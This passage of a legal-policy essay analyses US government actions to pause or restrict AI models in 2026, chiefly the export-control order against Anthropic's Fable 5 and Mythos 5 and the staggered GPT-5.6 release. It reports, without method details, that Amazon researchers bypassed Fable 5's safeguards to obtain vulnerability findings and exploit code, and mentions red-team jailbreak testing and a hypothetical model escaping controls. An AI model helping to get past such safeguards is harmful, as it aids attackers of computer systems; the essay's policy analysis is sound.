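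The share also lets the government keep intervening. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick said that Trump would use the share to block it. An AI developer could face a similar danger if officials demand a permanent say in its business decisions in exchange for lifting a pause.

### Weak points in the procedure

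The orders against Ralls and Nippon Steel show how little a President has to explain. Obama, Biden and Trump all found that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, which is the wording of the statute. Those findings did not mention the bombing range in the Ralls case or the supply of steel in the Nippon Steel case. An AI developer that received such an order would not know what to fix. If officials had to name the dangerous capability and the test that revealed it, the developer could repair the model or show that the test was wrong.

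The time limits did little to help Nippon Steel, whose case took more than nine months to reach a decision, although a single round should take about three and a half. The companies asked for some of that time because they preferred delay to refusal. Requiring CFIUS to send the risk letter early in the first round would have helped them more than a tighter deadline, because it would have left time to negotiate. ByteDance's case shows a different gap in the rules, which let the government leave its own order unenforced for years.

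Secret evidence remains a problem even after *Ralls*. The company received the 3,487 pages more than two years after Obama's order, and it never saw the classified material that officials had also relied on. In a case about an AI model, the most important evidence could easily be classified, such as a test showing that the model can help someone build a biological weapon. A law could let an independent expert with a security clearance examine that evidence on the developer's behalf. This review would take time, so in an emergency it might have to happen after the order took effect.

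CFIUS may impose only conditions that resolve a security concern, but nobody is likely to enforce that limit. Once a company has accepted the terms and closed its deal, it has little reason to challenge them. Nippon Steel, for example, dropped its lawsuit within two weeks. An AI law could require officials to publish each condition with the hazard it addresses, and to end the condition when the hazard is gone.

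## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

CFIUS can stop a foreign investor from buying an AI company, but it probably cannot stop a foreign customer from using the company's models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what Americans may send abroad, to stop such use. It had previously applied them mainly to the chips that run AI models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), the government had never before enforced them to control access to a model.

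The order was formally a restriction, because American citizens and permanent residents could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone, which made the order a pause on those two models in practice.

### Eighteen days under the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

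Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials about it, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

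Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. Its other models stayed online.

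On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" on an attached list use Mythos 5. The permission also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the two sides had been holding intense daily talks. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

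The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because officials could choose which organisations to trust with Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on its safeguards. It also suggests that the first order was broader than necessary. Amazon had reported a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied governments' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss.

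### The "is informed" letter and its two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can immediately require one company to get an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, sends these letters privately and without inviting public comment. It has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters usually concern a few named customers, but the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

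Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 15 CFR 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

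The regulation allows an immediate order, but it covers only a short list of countries and a specific kind of user. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it considers a licence requirement for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented. Lutnick did not explain how a hospital in Denmark, for example, might pass the model to a Chinese military-intelligence user.

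The statute is not tied to particular countries, but it may require more procedure. Two Democratic and two Republican House members raised this in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, why it could skip that process. If Commerce may lawfully skip it, it can take a model offline worldwide on its own. By contrast, several departments must examine a foreign takeover, and only the President can prohibit it.

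Lutnick's order also relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American company that gives controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office has exported them to India. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

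### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The central legal question about the order is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in another country uses Fable 5. If an accountant in Toronto asks the model a question, the model runs on a computer that Anthropic controls, and the answer is sent back to Toronto. The accountant never receives the model's weights or source code.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. Export rules cover intangible technology, and model weights fit that description well. But weights that stay on Anthropic's servers never reach an ordinary user, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees. To cover users, the government could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software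 for cyberattacks. Detailed help with such an attack might qualify.

That theory covers dangerous answers, not answers to the accountant's tax question. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. He also called it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export at all. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which laws Lutnick had cited.

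Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, finds the theory much more strained. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. The agency has usually treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Lutnick also could not easily rely on the theory about dangerous answers, because his letter named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build.

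The government's best reply may be distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way. The essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of slow, difficult copying doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one. This is a good argument, but it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reconstructing source code.

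BIS's past statements also support the narrower reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on, the agency treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Its supporters presumably thought existing law did not already cover such access.

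Other statutes might not have served Lutnick any better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but they were issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

The government's case is therefore strongest for foreign employees who can handle the weights and weakest for foreign customers. But the reported danger came from what customers could do with Fable 5. Congress could address this mismatch by regulating access to hosted models directly, without classifying it as an export.

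### What a court could review, and the Legion LegalTech suit

Even a strained legal theory may survive in court, because section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under the Act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A company that receives an "is informed" letter therefore cannot ask a judge to strike it down as arbitrary and capricious, and cannot use the APA's provision for a stay. This removes most of the protection American companies normally have against a federal agency.

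Despite the exemption, a company can still bring constitutional claims, such as retaliation for its speech or a denial of due process. The *Ralls* court allowed a due-process claim despite a much more explicit ban on judicial review. A company can also argue that officials went entirely beyond the statute, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce Department blacklist. The D.C. Circuit declined to lift the listing while the case continued, because the company had not shown that officials had likely broken a clear and mandatory limit in the Act. The meaning of "export" is uncertain enough that Commerce might win under this test even if the Harvard essay's reading is better.

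Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in America with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

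A week later Lutnick withdrew the order. No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported, and the withdrawal gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot. Legion could have cited the *Ralls* ruling on short-lived orders, but Ralls was challenging an order against itself. Legion would have had to show that Commerce was reasonably likely to cut off its access again, and it knew much less than Anthropic about how likely that was.

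### Two accounts of the hazard

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a user could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help that amounted to a working cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and he described the order as a reluctant last resort.

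Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the order probably a misunderstanding. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

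The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best evidence. If free or cheaper models could do the same work, removing Fable 5 would hardly have slowed an attacker. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and its first statement, on June 12, mentioned only minor vulnerabilities and not the code. The comparison also doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could reasonably have worried that a bypass that worked on an easy task would soon work on harder ones. Anthropic says this bypass exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, and Commerce has published no evidence that it did.

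Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic did not say which American agency took part or how much of the testing that agency did.

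After the order, Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, had examined both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce also issued the order, so if Anthropic described CAISI's view fairly, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that Lutnick treated as inadequate in his letter. But strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, and CAISI may have judged the original version only after the shutdown.

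The two accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. A compulsory order is much easier to defend if Anthropic had refused a specific request to fix a specific problem, but it looks hasty if officials gave only a vague verbal warning. The four House members asked when officials first contacted Anthropic, whether they showed it the evidence and how long they gave it to respond. The answers would resolve much of this dispute. By comparison, the FDA must normally try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before stopping a drug trial, and it would at least have had to defend skipping that step.

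### The conditions for lifting the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The fix took about two weeks. This supports Sacks's view that the problem was fixable, though Anthropic might have been able to do the same work with Fable 5 still online, or with only its cybersecurity uses switched off.

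In his letter of June 30, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and let the government test the fixes. It also promised to cooperate on a common industry standard and to provide a "significant" but unspecified amount of computing power for government testing and research.

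The promises about jailbreaks and malicious activity respond to what Amazon found, but those about future models and shared research go well beyond it. Anthropic may have been happy to make them, since it had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and says it wants rules like these for the whole industry. But it announced them while its newest models were offline, much as Nippon Steel agreed to a golden share while a prohibition was blocking its acquisition. Nobody outside the talks can tell which promises Anthropic volunteered and which it had to make to get its models back online.

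The commitments have no published end date. Lutnick reserved the right to consider restoring the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are undisclosed, so outsiders could not judge whether a later accusation of a breach was fair.

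### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

Many people doubted the government's motives in June because of what the Pentagon had done to Anthropic in February. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contracts that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

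On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

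The designations banned government business with Anthropic, but ordinary customers could still use Claude. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts because the laws behind them have different rules on review.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Blocked the designation and Trump's directive for the time being |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law, but sped up the case |
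| August 27 | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sharply criticized the government in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had first relied on a fear that Anthropic could use a back door to access Claude after the military installed it, but by the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that it could not. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that had become hostile in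 the press.

Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She thought the officials' conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before the Pentagon's measures against it, and his department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures, because the government had shown no urgency. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government was expected to fight the ruling.

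The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable. In September the two judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented.

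The rulings can coexist for now because they concern different statutes and the San Francisco court was also reviewing the wider ban on contractors. They are still hard to reconcile. Lin found no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own model, but the D.C. Circuit majority found that depending on Claude was risky enough and that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

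### Was the June order retaliation?

The suspicion is reasonable. Lutnick acted against a company that his colleagues had publicly attacked three and a half months earlier. He gave no reasons, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to expel Anthropic.

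The government can answer most of this. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious reason to want Anthropic's models offline. A department other than Hegseth's issued the order, and his pleasure at it does not prove that he influenced it. Lutnick also negotiated daily, let some users back after two weeks and lifted the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards, which an official trying to ruin the company would not have done. That same month the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so its concern was not limited to Anthropic. However, that was a request made before a launch, whereas the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

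A retaliation claim usually depends on whether officials would have done the same thing without a retaliatory motive. In the Pentagon case, Lin found that the government could not show this. The government has better evidence for the June order, because Amazon had reported a real bypass of the safeguards. It would still need to explain why that bypass justified a worldwide shutdown when, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same work.

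The public evidence does not show that Lutnick acted to punish Anthropic, but it doesn't rule that out either, largely because he never published his reasons. A short written finding that compared Fable 5 with its competitors on the same test could have addressed much of the suspicion. Officials could have written it within a few days of the shutdown and left out the details of the bypass.

### Answers to the seven questions

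| Question | What the law provides | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Department | Lutnick signed the letters |
| On what trigger? | Risk of diversion to certain foreign military-intelligence users, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Amazon's report that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| With what evidence, and who carries the burden? | An "unacceptable risk" under the regulation, with no required disclosure | Anthropic received verbal evidence, then had to satisfy Commerce to get the order lifted |
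| How widely does it reach? | Exports, including deemed exports; remote use is disputed | Two models and every foreign national, and in practice every user |
| How long does it last? | No fixed limit | 18 days, with partial relief after 14 |
| Who reviews it, and how soon? | No APA review; courts can hear constitutional claims and claims that officials clearly exceeded the statute | No reported ruling before the withdrawal |
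| How does it end? | Commerce grants a licence or withdraws the requirement | Commerce withdrew it after Anthropic made commitments, and may restore it |

The order took two models offline worldwide within hours, without first going through a court or a committee. Inspectors can close a coal mine just as quickly, but the operator can rely on the mining law's five-day and 30-day limits. Export law gave Anthropic no similar protection. The company got its models back because Lutnick agreed to release them, and he had no legal deadline for deciding.

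## Voluntary federal review of new models and the staggered release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the White House asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to hold back a new model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations for thirteen days. OpenAI had no order to appeal, and the White House later denied that the company had needed its permission. The White House made the request in anticipation of a review programme that President Trump had ordered on June 2, 2026, but that officials had not yet designed.

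### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The President can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but not to impose new duties on private companies unless a statute grants that power. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), therefore relies on developers to cooperate. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

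The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

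The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage that follows. If a developer gave officials a model on September 1 and its partners received it on October 1, the public might wait another week or three months without anyone missing a deadline. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft, which Trump abruptly decided not to sign in May, would have allowed up to 90 days of government access before wider release.

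Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* said this rules out an FDA for AI, but that a future mandatory system could still build on the benchmark.

The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored section 3(c). It would have to argue that they lacked statutory authority. Just Security expected courts to block any compulsory permit that had no plausible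 statutory basis. Officials can avoid that problem by making a request, which does not require statutory authority.

### Thirteen days of limited access

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol, the strongest, was OpenAI's best model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its internal safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

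Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to stagger the release. They wanted the government to test the model first, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the plan on Wednesday, June 24, The Information reported. He also discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick that day, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limited preview began that Friday.

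Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sending names to officials and receiving feedback. OpenAI's public announcement said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean anything from a courtesy notice to a veto.

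OpenAI didn't name the first 20 or so organisations or say what kinds they were. On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. So officials were helping to decide who could use the newest models of two competing companies. In August, De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had access but that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A bank left off the list would not know whether it had failed a security check or had never been considered.

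The preview also covered Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Terra as competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5. Holding back a cheaper model of similar ability would do little for security. The government may still have had a reason to include the smaller models, because OpenAI found that all three became much better at hacking tasks when given more time to reason. It is unclear whether officials asked for all three to be included or OpenAI chose to launch them together.

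OpenAI had planned an open launch, and Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it. The company said it had agreed because this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It did not want such a process to become the long-term default, partly because the process kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and late that night the company announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official disputed the source's description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope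 "rest entirely with the companies".

That is probably right as a statement of law, since no known rule prevented OpenAI from launching on June 26. But the company had dropped its planned launch at the government's request and announced a new date only after further tests and meetings. The official's statement would have been far more useful to OpenAI if it had been made in writing in June, before the testing had finished.

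### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. On August 4 it showed the text to staff from the major developers but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), so the White House chose to keep the framework private. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed how little outsiders knew about it.

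Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. The table compares the order with their description, taken mostly from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, neither clearly defined |
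| Who reviews | The NSA Director designates covered models | Officials from several offices, with no single one in charge |
| Length | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| Security during review | Protections for confidentiality and trade secrets | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
| Early access | Developers and officials choose partners together | Unclear who qualifies, including foreign governments |
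| Appeal | None | None reported |

One person familiar with the framework described its definition of a covered model as the government telling developers, "you know what I mean". This vagueness matters less while participation is truly voluntary, but if officials expect every leading developer to take part, they can decide afterwards that a company should have submitted a model. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. This makes the tests more realistic, but any delay then comes after the company has planned its launch, when it has the most to lose.

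Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. They noted that these models were still less capable than the best American closed models, which is a reasonable ground for giving them lower priority. But the exemption is hard to defend as a permanent rule. Review before release matters most for open models because nobody can recall them afterward.

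Smaller developers have a different complaint. A company that has never seen the framework cannot prepare for it, while its larger competitors at least know what officials told them in August. Critics warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race (Nolan, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

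### The September accord and its December deadlines

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves".

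The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls should help ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

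None of these published commitments requires a company to stop a model after a bad audit. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could still affect later pauses by producing evidence. An auditor's report that a model had escaped its controls would give officials a much better basis for an order than a telephone call from a competitor, and a clean report would help a developer resist an order. But the reports can have these effects only if the government sees them, and the announced deadlines do not establish whether it will.

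### Why OpenAI had nothing to appeal

To challenge a request under the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer would have to meet the *Bennett* test for final agency action. OpenAI would not have broken any law by refusing or gained any legal right by agreeing, so government lawyers would argue that the request had no legal effect. They could cite the White House's denial that it approves releases. They might also argue that the two White House offices only advise the President and are not "agencies" under the Act.

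A judge would have little to examine even if the case went ahead. Courts normally assess an agency's reasons from its records, but neither the White House nor OpenAI has published a written request, a finding about GPT-5.6 or an explanation of why some customers received access and others did not. By contrast, when Vanda sued over a clinical hold, the FDA had to defend a decision it had acknowledged as its own.

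OpenAI had reason to accept a delay even if it was free to refuse. Less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman, Lutnick had cut off Anthropic's models on ninety minutes' notice, under a law that exempts export controls from ordinary court review. If OpenAI refused a delay of a few weeks, it risked a longer one that it would struggle to challenge. It also had to think about future models and its government contracts. Most companies in that position would agree, even if officials never mentioned Anthropic.

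*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls the order against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later frontier model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as a "soft compliance" system. She thought a company would have no real room to refuse once the White House saw a security risk, Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Neither has shown that anyone threatened OpenAI. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so it may have cooperated for other reasons too.

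### *Bantam Books*, *Vullo* and the line between persuasion and coercion

The Constitution provides another route to court, because officials can violate the First Amendment without issuing a formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone. But it wrote in the notices that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done about the listed books. The distributor stopped selling them, and four publishers sued.

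Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. The Supreme Court rejected this, noting that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It held that the state was running an informal system of censorship without the safeguards of a formal one, because the publishers received no notice or hearing and no judge supervised the lists.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It held that officials may criticize and persuade, but may not coerce a company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. A challenger must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand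 as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The evidence about GPT-5.6 is mixed on these factors. The exact words of the request are unknown, and no public account describes a stated penalty. OpenAI called its decision a step towards wider release and did not say that officials had threatened it. The challenger's strongest factor is regulatory power. The two White House offices could not ban the model themselves, but the Rhode Island commission could not ban books either, and Lutnick had just used his power against OpenAI's main competitor. Emails or testimony linking the request to that order could greatly strengthen the challenger's case.

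The challenger would also have to show that the government had targeted protected speech, which was obvious with books but is unsettled for AI models. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. Officials would say they were worried about hacking, not the opinions GPT-5.6 expressed. That would be a strong answer to a claim based on *Vullo*, which concerns efforts to punish or suppress speech. *Bantam Books* might help the challenger more, because the publishers won largely on the lack of safeguards and did not have to prove that officials were hostile to their views. The challenger's case would be far stronger under either precedent if officials had asked OpenAI to change the model's political answers before release.

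OpenAI has little reason to sue the officials who will review its next model. An excluded customer would be a more likely challenger, much as the publishers sued when the distributor gave in. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had limited federal officials' contacts with social media companies. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek a preliminary injunction because they had not shown that officials probably caused past restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause more. A GPT-5.6 customer could show causation more easily, since OpenAI publicly attributed the limited launch to the government, but the customer would still have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have served it. After July 9, the customer would also need evidence that officials were likely to restrict its access again.

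### Informality and its price

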